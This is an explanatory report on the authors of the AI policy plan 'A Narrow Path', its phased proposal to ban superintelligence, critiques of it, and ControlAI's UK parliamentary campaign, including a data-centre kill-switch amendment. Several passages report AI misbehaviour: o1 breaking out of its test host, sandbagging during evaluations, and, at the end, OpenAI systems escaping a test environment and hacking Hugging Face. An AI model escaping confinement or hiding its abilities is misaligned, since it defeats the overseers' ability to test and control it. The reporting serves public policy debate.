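# The authors of A Narrow Path: Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport

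## The four authors and the founding of ControlAI

*A Narrow Path* is an October 2024 policy plan to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI for at least 20 years. It credits Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport as its authors. Miotti founded ControlAI, the non-profit campaign group behind the plan. The group has since taken the plan's central demand to legislators in several countries. The four brought experience in consultancy, advocacy and forecasting more than in technical AI research, which matters when deciding how much weight to give different parts of the plan. Much more is publicly known about Miotti than about Newport, who has almost no public record.

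Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI more capable than humans at nearly all tasks. ControlAI's definition varies slightly. A note on its *Campaign against Deepfakes* describes systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", a much higher standard than outperforming individual experts. Elsewhere the group defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. It is narrower than "existential risk" or "x-risk", which many writers also use for a permanent loss of human control, though Miotti uses the terms almost interchangeably. Bilge claims to be a superforecaster, a person with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts.

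### Andrea Miotti before ControlAI

Miotti trained in politics and Asian affairs rather than computing. Miotti's entry in The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists a politics degree from Nottingham, an exchange year in Hong Kong, Chinese language study in Taiwan and a double master's in public policy from the London School of Economics and Peking University. In early jobs, Miotti researched Chinese influence in Africa, spent the summer of 2017 at the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific writing two papers on trade among Asia's poorest countries, and edited economics and Asia coverage for the publication Election Day from 2019 to 2021.

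Miotti moved into technology policy in September 2021 as a consultant in the Brussels office of BCW, a communications and public affairs firm. Miotti stayed until June 2022, then became head of strategy and governance at Conjecture, a London AI safety company that Connor Leahy had co-founded three months earlier. Leahy, its chief executive, had become known through EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built some of the first open-source large language models. The Conjecture job was Miotti's first in AI safety and began a little over a year before ControlAI was founded. The Org later listed Miotti as an adviser to Conjecture.

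### How ControlAI began

ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the group's founding to October 2023, in the weeks before the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A bulletin from another pressure group, Campaign for AI Safety (2023), supports that date. Written between the protests of 21 October and the summit's opening on 1 November, it said ControlAI was already campaigning in London on a bigger scale than Campaign for AI Safety was with its billboards. It also reported a poll by ControlAI and the pollster YouGov, in which 74% of respondents thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities and 60% backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. ControlAI published a plan for such a ban a full year later.

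Its first target was the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which an AI company commits to stronger safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability. ControlAI argued that these policies looked cautious but let companies keep building more powerful models without limit, and it wanted no government to endorse them at Bletchley. The group credits its campaign with keeping scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué and with the Prime Minister's refusal to use the term when asked, but offers no evidence that the campaign caused either. Campaign for AI Safety was running its own billboards against scaling at the time, and the protest group PauseAI had called a demonstration at the summit, so it is hard to tell which group's pressure had an effect, if any did.

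ControlAI's next campaign concerned the European Union's new AI law. *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* describes a late attempt, in November 2023, to exempt foundation models (general-purpose AI models on which other firms build applications) from the law. ControlAI argued that an exemption would leave the most powerful systems unregulated and push liability for any harm onto the small businesses that used them. The final text, agreed in early December and passed on 13 March 2024, covered foundation models, with special rules for those whose training used more than a specified number of calculations. ControlAI lists the exemption among the things it defeated. A group about two months old can hardly have settled a negotiation among EU institutions and 27 member states, though it may well have added to the press attention.

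ControlAI's third campaign, which lasted longer than the earlier ones, ran from December 2023 to June 2024 and called for a ban on deepfakes. ControlAI defined these as AI-generated voices, images or videos of real people, made without consent, that a reasonable person would think are real. British law at the time slowed the sharing of non-consensual sexual imagery. In its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI asked for liability to extend to the people who produce deepfakes and those who make the technology for it. Parliamentary lawyers helped the group draft a complete bill, and it had an amendment ready for any MP willing to attach it to existing legislation. By ControlAI's count, 64 UK legislators from both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures signed up, ranging from John McDonnell and Richard Burgon on the Labour left to Danny Kruger and Miriam Cates on the Conservative right.

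Deepfakes have little to do with human extinction, but Leahy argued in a January 2024 interview with *TIME* that regulating them was a first step towards stopping AI from killing everyone. The campaign also brought ControlAI, which had few allies, the support of organisations that mostly had no interest in AI risk. This risked people signing for one cause and being counted as supporters of another. The deepfakes statement does not mention extinction, however, so nobody who signed it endorsed a view on that. On the forum LessWrong, ControlAI's leaders have faced a broader accusation of "strategic conflation" over existential risk. Miotti rejects it, and responded with a list of articles, speeches and testimony about extinction going back to 2023. In November 2024, ControlAI opened a superintelligence campaign in Parliament that again used a short statement, a public list of named supporters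 and a ready-made bill.

### Legal form, and the tie to Conjecture

According to its *About Us*, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee in the UK and a 501(c)(4) in the US. The UK form has no shareholders and is used by many British non-profits. The US form is the tax category for social welfare organisations, which may lobby far more freely than American charities but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts from tax. By March 2026 the group also worked in Canada and Germany, with one member of staff in each (ControlAI, 2026). The organisation describes itself as run like a startup, and Miotti writes that the people who began its work with lawmakers had no insider networks and at most a few years in policy. Miotti considers this a strength, because a method that does not depend on rare contacts is easier to copy in other countries.

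Accounts differ on who founded the group. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, part of an online reference work on AI risk, lists Leahy as a co-founder from November 2023 and marks the claim as confirmed with 95% confidence. A language model made that check by comparing the entry with one text that said the same thing, so it confirms only that someone had made the claim. The date is a month late, since ControlAI was already campaigning in London in October.

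ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, however, calls Miotti the founder and CEO. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* credits Leahy with founding EleutherAI and Conjecture but lists only one role at ControlAI, US Executive Director. A copy of the group's leadership page from 20 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI About Page*, names only Miotti. It is hard to see why the group would leave a founding role out of Leahy's biography, where it could only help. On this evidence, Miotti is the founder. Leahy was an ally from the first weeks, publicly supporting ControlAI's demand for a pause in October 2023, and later became an adviser.

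Titles may still understate the connection. Leahy ran Conjecture, where Miotti had worked in the year before ControlAI appeared. In October 2024, the month *A Narrow Path* came out, the two men and three co-authors published *The Compendium*, which argues at length that superintelligence threatens extinction. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and moved to ControlAI. He now leads its American work from Washington, where ControlAI says it has briefed members of Congress and their staff more than 100 times since mid-2025. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, quotes Leahy in support of the bill and identifies him as US Executive Director of ControlAI. Miotti was still using the title of founder and CEO in November 2026.

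### Tolga Bilge

Bilge is the forecaster of the four. On Bluesky, Bilge lists a job as AI policy researcher at ControlAI, the title "Superforecaster", and two projects on an international AI treaty. One, aitreaty.org, is an open letter calling for such a treaty, and the other, taisc.org, is a proposal for what it could contain. Both deal with how to bind many countries at once, a problem *A Narrow Path* covers at greater length. Bilge also writes a newsletter, and used it at the end of 2024 to review two years of AI politics, concluding that the situation had worsened after early success.

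Tolga Bilge's forecasting can be checked against a public record, unlike most claims to expertise in AI policy. Bilge's profile on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform where volunteers estimate the probability of geopolitical and technological events, shows 529 forecasts on 100 questions. The activity stops around New Year 2025. Some of the reasoning is also public. Bilge put the chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan within six months at 3%, and when explaining why that might be wrong, wrote that "3% probability events happen 3% of the time".

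The scores on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Tolga Bilge* are relative Brier scores. A Brier score measures the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. In its simplest version, an event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, so a forecast of 7% for something that then happens scores (1 − 0.07)², or about 0.86, while a forecast of 95% scores 0.0025. A relative score compares a forecaster's error with the crowd's, and a score below zero means the forecaster did better than the crowd.

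On the 20 most recently listed results, Bilge beat the crowd eight times, did worse eleven times and tied once. Most of the gaps are tiny because nearly everyone was close to certain and right. The average gap is about +0.02, slightly worse than the crowd, because of two bad results, +0.31 and +0.22, on overlapping periods of the same question about a coup in Africa. Bilge also misjudged a question about AI, giving a 7% chance around New Year 2025 that a Chinese language model would reach the top three of a leading public ranking within twelve months. The question closed on 23 January, so early that a model must have done so.

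Twenty results are a small part of the record, and the profile shows an overall accuracy rank of 130th but not how many people were ranked. It shows that Bilge has a serious habit of forecasting, but it is not enough on its own to justify the label of superforecaster. The label may be based on results elsewhere, since Bilge also has an account on another platform, Good Judgment Open.

### Dave Kasten

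Before moving into AI policy, Kasten was a management consultant at McKinsey and Booz Allen, where he worked for government agencies in defence, regulation and national security, according to Palisade Research, his present employer. He also worked in corporate strategy at the video game company Activision Blizzard. Palisade says he then "worked with" "a UK-based AI policy nonprofit" to develop its policy proposals. Palisade does not name the non-profit, but it is probably ControlAI, since Kasten co-wrote its plan. "Worked with" suggests he was an outside contributor more than a member of staff.

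Palisade Research is an American non-profit that tests AI systems' hacking abilities and whether people can keep control of those systems. Palisade wrote in *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising appeal of December 2025, that Kasten had joined that year to lead its first full-time presence in Washington, where its staff had previously made only occasional visits. Kasten is its head of policy, a job that Optro's podcast interview *Balancing rapid capabilities and national security* describes as engaging policymakers and informing public debate. Of the three authors whose careers are on record, he is the only one who has left work connected with ControlAI for another organisation, and he still works on the same subject.

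### James Newport and the question of credit

A Narrow Path credits James Newport as its fourth author, but no reliable biography connects that credit with a career, an employer or any other publication. Many people named James Newport have public profiles, and matching the author to one of them would be guesswork. Newport's role in the drafting is also unclear.

The LessWrong post that announced *A Narrow Path* on 7 October 2024 (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) lists the accounts of Miotti, Kasten and Bilge, but not Newport. A byline there requires a forum account, so Newport's absence is poor evidence that he contributed less. ControlAI's staff list includes Miotti and Bilge but not Kasten or Newport. The list also omits Leahy, which suggests that it dates from before March 2026, and it does not establish who was on the payroll in 2024.

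The plan soon became publicly associated with Miotti. That October, Miotti presented it alone on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in an episode titled *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Miotti's later list of ControlAI's public work includes the entry "Andrea Miotti publishes A Narrow Path", with no co-authors. The entry fairly reflects who has spoken for the plan since, but all four share credit for writing it.

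## The plan of October 2024 and how it was received

The four authors took it as given that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They asked what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, with countries acting together and none imposing rules on the rest.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast in October 2024, Miotti called the plan's 20-year figure a "forcing function", because it makes people who write policy ask whether the whole package would hold until the deadline instead of settling for measures that help a little. He also guessed that superintelligence was three to fifteen years away, and that governments might need most of 20 years to build new institutions and a new science. The low figure came from a public estimate by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the high one from the possibility that scaling slows down and progress depends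 on better algorithms. On those guesses, superintelligence would arrive before the institutions and the science were ready, so the plan begins with a prohibition.

### Phase 0: Safety

In Phase 0, each country would immediately pass laws and set up regulators, and a treaty would bind countries to the same rules. The laws would enforce four safety conditions: no AIs improving AIs, no environmental breakout, no unbounded AIs and no superintelligent AIs. This wording comes from ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief that restates the proposals for national governments.

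Miotti considers the ban on AIs improving AIs essential because every other limit depends on it. A government can cap what a system does today, but the cap means little if the system can build a stronger successor faster than people can follow. To keep ordinary software out of the ban, the authors coined the term "found systems" for programs that come out of mathematical optimisation instead of being written line by line by a person. A computer adjusts a huge set of numbers until the output scores well, and nobody designs or fully understands the result. The ban covers found systems that improve other found systems. It still allows people to improve AI and handwritten code to optimise handwritten code.

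Environmental breakout means that an AI gets out of the virtual or physical space to which its developer has confined it. An example came in September 2024, weeks before the plan came out, when OpenAI reported on a test in which its model o1 faced a hacking challenge that was accidentally broken. The model gained access to the machine hosting the test, started a new copy of the challenge and solved that. It never left the server, and Miotti accepts that people will dispute whether this counts as a breakout, but he wants outside inspectors to decide such cases instead of the company. ControlAI's rule is so broad that a regulator who judged the extent of an AI's access to outside systems unsafe could forbid it even when authorised. This would give the regulator a say over almost any AI agent that works on the internet.

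An AI is unbounded if its developer cannot show in advance what it will be unable to do. Engineers calculate how much traffic a bridge will carry before they build it, and Miotti wants AI developers to provide similar assurance through a safety case, a robust argument that the system will not use some dangerous capability. This is fairly easy for narrow AI. A network that reads cancer scans will not hack computers, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, outputs only protein structures. For a general model, Miotti would accept a guarantee that it had learned no chemistry, directly or indirectly, but conceded on the podcast that nobody had yet bounded a general system. A regulator would therefore have had to either stop every general-purpose model on the market in 2024 or apply the rule leniently and accept whatever tests the companies already ran.

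The ban on superintelligent AIs runs into a problem of measurement, since nobody has an agreed scale of general intelligence. The authors fall back mainly on compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, and build a licensing system on it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. ControlAI's brief gives these figures:

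| Licence | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train | Present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Track hardware and check the identity of customers |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Keep the modified model within the safety rules; approval is automatic if it gains no significant capability |

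For American legislators, ControlAI added that new submissions substantially similar to existing licences would also be approved automatically, though the models would still need clearance from sector regulators.

Under the plan, a regulator that caught a developer breaking the prohibitions could take away its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. It could also fire whole teams and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. An AI Safety Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

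Under A Narrow Path, a company that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the training threshold, would need a training licence and would have to hand over its risk plan. In a data centre that runs at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the training would take 58 days. That speed is 100 times the compute threshold, so the data centre's operator would need a compute licence and would have to know who the customer was. If another firm then built a legal assistant on the finished model, it would need an application licence, which it would get automatically unless it had made the model significantly more capable. The four prohibitions would apply throughout. If the company's previous model had helped considerably in building the new one, the project would break the ban on AIs improving AIs. Miotti's example was GPT-4 helping to develop GPT-5. The company could still use AI to transcribe its engineers'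 meetings or to design chips.

If the run used only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company would no longer need a training licence, but the prohibitions would still apply and the data centre would still need its own licence. The two thresholds fit together quite well, because a developer could hardly train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP in one unlicensed data centre. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which takes only about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, would need 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

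### Phase 1: Stability

Phase 1 is meant to keep countries from abandoning their limits on AI when rivals press ahead with theirs. Miotti models it on nuclear arms control. An international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor stocks of computing power and check that countries license developers and enforce the safety conditions. Countries would also monitor one another. Computing power would be tracked as uranium is, because it requires large, expensive machines that few companies can supply. Miotti pointed out that the comparison is limited, because an AI agent, unlike a warhead, acts on its own and may behave more like a hostile force than a weapon.

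Phase 1 also includes GUARD, a joint international project on aligning AI with human intentions. A reader on the forum where the authors announced the plan compared GUARD to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. The reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions as companies do, which might win over the industry and shorten the dangerous period. Selling them might also bring back the commercial pressure that the authors want to remove.

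Non-proliferation would restrict the release of a sufficiently powerful AI system's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Gus Docker, host of the Future of Life Institute podcast, put it to Miotti that an agency controlling what everyone on Earth may build sounds authoritarian. Miotti replied that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in the back garden either, and few people call that tyranny. Miotti also argued that spreading dangerous AI would eventually lead to more surveillance, because a state would have to watch every home if each had a dangerous system, whereas it can watch a few data centres without intruding on anyone's privacy. I find no flaw in the point about privacy, but it doesn't settle who would control the agency.

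### Phase 2: Flourishing

Once superintelligence is blocked and the agreement is holding, Phase 2 turns to AI that transforms the economy and science but stays a tool under human control. A Narrow Path argues that this requires a science of intelligence, and before that a way to measure intelligence. Miotti compares the present to the time before thermometers, when people could tell hot from cold but had no scale and so could predict little. Similarly, anyone can see that a mouse is more intelligent than a flower, but nobody can put a number on how GPT-4 compares with a mouse.

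AI companies do have scaling laws, which relate a model's general performance to the computation and data used to train it. Miotti complains that these are observed regularities with no theory behind them. A developer can use them to predict that ten times the computation will give a better model, but not whether that model will be able to persuade people or write code at a professional level. With a real measure, developers could predict such abilities before training, and regulators could limit the abilities themselves instead of counting calculations.

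Unlike temperature, however, intelligence may not be a single quantity. Miotti defines it as the ability to accomplish goals, so any score depends on which goals are chosen. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures better than any human but can do nothing else. If there is no single scale, regulators would need a separate measure for each dangerous ability, which would still be useful but much less tidy.

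### Objections from readers

The plan drew plenty of feedback, "both positive and negative", according to the notes for a London Futurists podcast episode with Miotti, *A narrow path to a good future with AI*. Much of the detailed criticism came from readers of the forum announcement, and the first objection was to the ban on AIs improving AIs. One reader thought the ban would stop few dangers that the other three conditions did not already cover, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The authors answered that the ban applies only to found systems, a very small part of all AI activity, and does not affect most harmless software. The reader replied that nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, is a found system.

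The reader was right about the definition, and Miotti also uses ChatGPT as an example of a found system. But the ban outlaws using found systems to improve one another, not the systems themselves, so somebody who drafts letters with ChatGPT would notice no change. The ban would place a heavy burden on AI developers. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work on the next ones. He would leave borderline cases to the courts.

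Another reader checked the introduction's first four claims against their footnotes. The reader accepted the claims that companies expect superintelligence and that leading figures acknowledge the risk, but found the other two poorly supported, though they might well be true. For the claim that AI can rival humanity, the paper cited a March 2023 article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It gave no source for the claim that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Another commenter disputed the claim about companies' expectations. The paper said that companies call superintelligence a matter of "when", but one of its two sources was an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, and both sources hedged with words like "could". These problems don't affect the policies, but they are an avoidable weakness in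 a document written to persuade legislators.

The most damaging objection, from a reader who had written a rival plan, was that monitoring large data centres does little to stop people from finding more efficient ways to train AI. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability tenfold, a model that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10²⁴, below the licensing threshold for training. A data centre at the compute threshold could then train it in 116 days instead of three years.

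Miotti had conceded much of this on the podcast, calling compute only the best available proxy. Researchers had already built much better models with the same amount of computation by following the Chinchilla scaling laws, and o1 gained ability by computing longer when it answered, which a limit on training does not cover. Miotti replied that the plan has defence in depth, because its prohibitions apply to small models as well as large ones. However, a regulator that relies on compute licences to find dangerous projects may never learn of a small one.

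One reader worried that a company would hesitate to shut down its own profitable model in an emergency, and proposed giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if the regulator used it needlessly. The reader then noticed that A Narrow Path proposed something similar for later, using controls built into the chips.

A reader of an AI policy newsletter objected that A Narrow Path asks the US government to wish away an industrial revolution. The reader preferred to offer researchers subsidised computing power if they accepted loose supervision. Miotti has a fair reply to the first point, because the plan leaves most AI alone and Miotti expects most labour to be automated even without superintelligence.

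### The red-teaming sprint and the problem of China

In June 2025 Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a short competition with ControlAI in which participants looked for ways the plan could fail. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* preserves an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who reviewed all six policies of Phase 0. Giftson found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on capabilities, an unfair licensing system and too little reason for states to sign the treaty. Giftson proposed oversight from chip manufacture onwards and a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, but wrote that even these would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. The reviewer agreed that states had too little incentive to sign and also picked out sandbagging, where an AI system hides its abilities during a test.

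Another participant, who had comments from Bilge and Kasten on a draft, asked whether the plan could work in China. A Narrow Path calls for national regulators that are independent of politics. The participant thought China's system could not provide them, because ministries, local governments and favoured companies put pressure on regulators. The participant suggested asking for competence and verification instead. China's nuclear safety bodies are part of ministries led by the Communist Party, yet they work alongside IAEA inspectors.

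Local officials are a related difficulty. Their careers depend on growth and prestige, so they may shield a successful local lab. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in two provinces under-reported emissions until the central government sent its own inspectors. The participant suggested international monitoring delivered as technical help, with equipment and training, along with more central supervision, but was unsure about the supervision because it is hard to reconcile with an independent regulator.

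Labs might evade the compute thresholds by keeping training runs small or using untracked chips. Security features in chips and better records of training would help, but only if data-centre operators and Chinese chipmakers cooperate. The participant also thought the Party committees already inside technology firms might be useful.

The deepest worry was that countries would defect. China has reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, but will have less once it can make its own. The United States, as the leader, may see little reason to sign. A Narrow Path deals with defection in Phase 1, after the treaty is in force. The participant wanted incentives from the start, which seems right to me. Countries that leave would face sanctions, and those that stay would get access to chips, senior roles in GUARD and a share of the profits from safe AI.

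 A state that joins for no clear benefit has no clear reason to stay.

### Later proposals

When they published the plan, the authors said they had found no other that tried to address the problem comprehensively. That claim depends heavily on what counts as comprehensive. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals going back to 2023. The footnotes to a summary of that review, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, cite Miotti's work with two co-authors on a "Multinational AGI Consortium" and the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Cass-Beggs and colleagues. The framework sorts AI into tiers. It would require licences for higher-risk systems, allow very high-risk ones only inside a joint international laboratory, and ban those posing extreme risks until adequate safeguards existed. This is close to the plan's combination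 of licensing, GUARD and prohibition.

Scholefield and colleagues recommended a conditional treaty. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* explains that countries would pause AI development once their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Governments may find that easier to sign than an immediate ban, but it relies on the institutes recognising the danger in time. Miotti and his co-authors doubt that anyone can yet measure that danger.

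Two later proposals answer the objection about algorithms better. One is *Keep the Future Human*, in which Aguirre (2025) also wants to prevent superintelligence and proposes an international limit on computation. In the online version, the agency in charge can lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers can prove their systems are safe. ControlAI's safety board could also move its thresholds, but Aguirre ties lowering the limit directly to improvements in algorithms.

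Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned of extinction from AI, went further in November 2025. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the size of training runs, while keeping today's safe applications available. *Why a research ban?*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by two of MIRI's leaders, argues that if powerful AI ever becomes trainable on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would need far more intrusive controls, which would fail sooner. A research ban addresses this risk, which *A Narrow Path* leaves open, but it would require policing what scientists study and publish.

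MIRI also starts from the diplomacy that the sprint participant found missing. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and verification is central to the draft because they do not trust each other. MIRI answers the worry that other countries would carry on by saying that the agreement does not need every state, as long as its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That control would weaken if a country outside the coalition learned to make advanced chips.

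## The campaign in the UK Parliament, November 2024 to December 2026

*A Narrow Path* depends on national laws, and ControlAI set out to build support for them one legislator at a time. It dates its first systematic briefings of British parliamentarians to November 2024, a month after the plan came out. About three staff members did the work.

### How the campaign works

A ControlAI staff member writes to a parliamentarian, who has usually never heard of the group, and asks for a meeting. They meet online or in person, and the staff member briefs the parliamentarian on superintelligence and the risk of extinction, then asks them to sign a short campaign statement. ControlAI lists the signatories on its website and encourages them to speak out and to act in Parliament through debates, amendments or a bill. It offers any willing MP a "surgical" draft bill to regulate frontier AI (the most advanced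 models), and has presented the text to the Prime Minister's office.

In March 2025 the group wrote up its method as the Direct Institutional Plan and invited others to copy it. The plan is to design concrete policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, take them directly to legislators, ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups, and ask each person for a public position. The Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network founded by some of ControlAI's staff, trains people with no lobbying experience to do this. But nearly all the measured results come from ControlAI's own employees, so it is still unclear whether the method works for anyone else.

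Members of the public can use an online tool to write to their representatives. Miotti, posting on LessWrong as Andrea (2026), reported that more than 30,000 people in the UK and the US had sent over 160,000 messages by January 2026. Emails seem to win few signatures on their own. In a study of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author estimated that over 10,000 emails from ControlAI's British subscribers had brought in five to ten signatories. Among parliamentarians who were not already supporters, about half of those who attended a briefing signed.

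### What the signatories signed

In the campaign's three-paragraph statement, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They welcome specialised AI for science and medicine, but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They call on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

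The campaign statement keeps much of the plan's reasoning, including the distinction between useful narrow AI and dangerous superintelligence and the call for binding law. It leaves out the prohibition, the 20-year term, the treaty, the licences and the compute thresholds, and it mentions extinction only as something others have warned about. A parliamentarian who wants strict rules for frontier AI but has no opinion on a ban could easily sign it.

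Miotti openly wanted to go further than the statement. In December 2025 California Insider quoted it alongside his view that countries "should prohibit the development of superintelligence". Some signatories agree, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, Browne (2026) argued that all governments should in principle be able to accept a prohibition, since none gains from a technology that nobody can control.

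In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, as "leading the charge" through ControlAI by July 2026. Berger wanted superintelligence formally recognized as a security threat, with guardrails, and thought global regulation must urgently be the goal. But she also counted serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities as part of success. Her position is compatible with the plan but falls well short of campaigning for a 20-year ban. The number of signatories therefore shows how many parliamentarians will express concern about superintelligence in public, but probably overstates how many want to prohibit it.

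### The count and the comparison with other campaigns

The list passed 100 names in December 2025, and Miotti gave the total as more than 110 in the report on ControlAI's first year or so of briefings. On 5 May 2026 it had 125 names, 93 of them at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Growth then seems to have slowed, as Ahmed gave the total as more than 125 at the end of July, and ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, gave the same figure in August.

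By May ControlAI had held over 160 meetings. If about half of them led to a signature, they produced roughly 80 signatures. The other 45 or so probably came from people who signed by email, signed before the meeting began or already supported the cause.

To find out whether 125 supporters was a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others that had sought public support in the UK, mostly from parliamentarians. They chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns that differed in method, size and subject. They recorded how many supporters each campaign gained, how long it took, what staff it had and any initial advantages, such as founders with political connections or celebrity backing.

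Three of the eight are especially useful for comparison. The People's Pledge campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on EU membership. Zero Hour has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020. Friends of the Earth ran the Big Ask, a campaign for a binding climate law, from 2005. The rates for MPs alone and the ranges in the last column of the table below are calculated from the study's raw figures.

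| Campaign | Supporters | All supporters per year | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament | Supporters per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 in 16 months | 94 | about 35 | about 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | 87 in about 12 months | 87 | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | 246 in about 5.5 years | 45 | about 35 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| Big Ask | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

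Based on these figures, lgonza and the co-author judged ControlAI among the fastest and most staff-efficient of the campaigns. They recommended it as one of the most cost-effective options for donors who take extinction risk seriously.

The headline rate overstates ControlAI's success with MPs, because its total also includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same pace as Zero Hour and at less than half the pace of the People's Pledge. It was also no more efficient than Zero Hour if Zero Hour had only one person working on Parliament. The overall rate falls from 94 a year to about 83 if measured from November 2024, when ControlAI says the briefings began.

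The better argument for ControlAI is that its subject was so new. lgonza and the co-author could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US Congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a public statement on extinction from AI before the campaign. Zero Hour, by contrast, began after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. It is impressive that ControlAI recruited MPs as fast as Zero Hour on a subject many of them had never heard of. The study also rates ControlAI's request as demanding, which is more doubtful, since signatories mainly ask the government to keep a promise it has already made.

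Both researchers disclosed that they belong to the Torchbearer Community and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They took their figures for the campaign from ControlAI's 2025 impact report, website and staff. Outsiders can check the names on the public list, but not the number of meetings, the staff time or the success rate. The researchers also acknowledged that some signatories might have reached the same views without a briefing, and that signatures are not laws. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, but ControlAI's campaign has not yet led to a comparable law.

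### The debates and the shutdown amendment

The House of Lords held debates on 8 and 29 January 2026, and lgonza and their co-author credit ControlAI with spearheading both. In the first, which Parallel Parliament (2026) republishes, one peer urged the government to acknowledge that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. These demands were much closer to *A Narrow Path* than to the campaign statement.

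Berger followed up on 3 February by asking when the government expected superintelligence and how it would affect the country. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. He pointed to the AI Security Institute, the government body that assesses serious AI risks. Westminster Brief (2026) also carries the exchange, in which the government promised to legislate where necessary, but carefully and without stifling innovation.

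In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, and ControlAI describes its work with Sobel on the proposal in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment, printed in full in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let ministers shut down a data centre, or the AI systems running in it, during an emergency. It defined an emergency as a breach of an important network that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to, and that posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown, and data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and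 hold regular drills.

ControlAI suggested that the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. This is generous, because the word appears only in a list of threats that ministers would have to report on every six months, and none of the shutdown powers depends on it.

MPs considered the amendment on 16 June alongside many others, but it never came to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists only three votes on amendments that day, all on other proposals, before the bill passed the Commons. Sobel then urged the Lords to take up the idea in the autumn, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. By then he could cite a real incident in which OpenAI's systems had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

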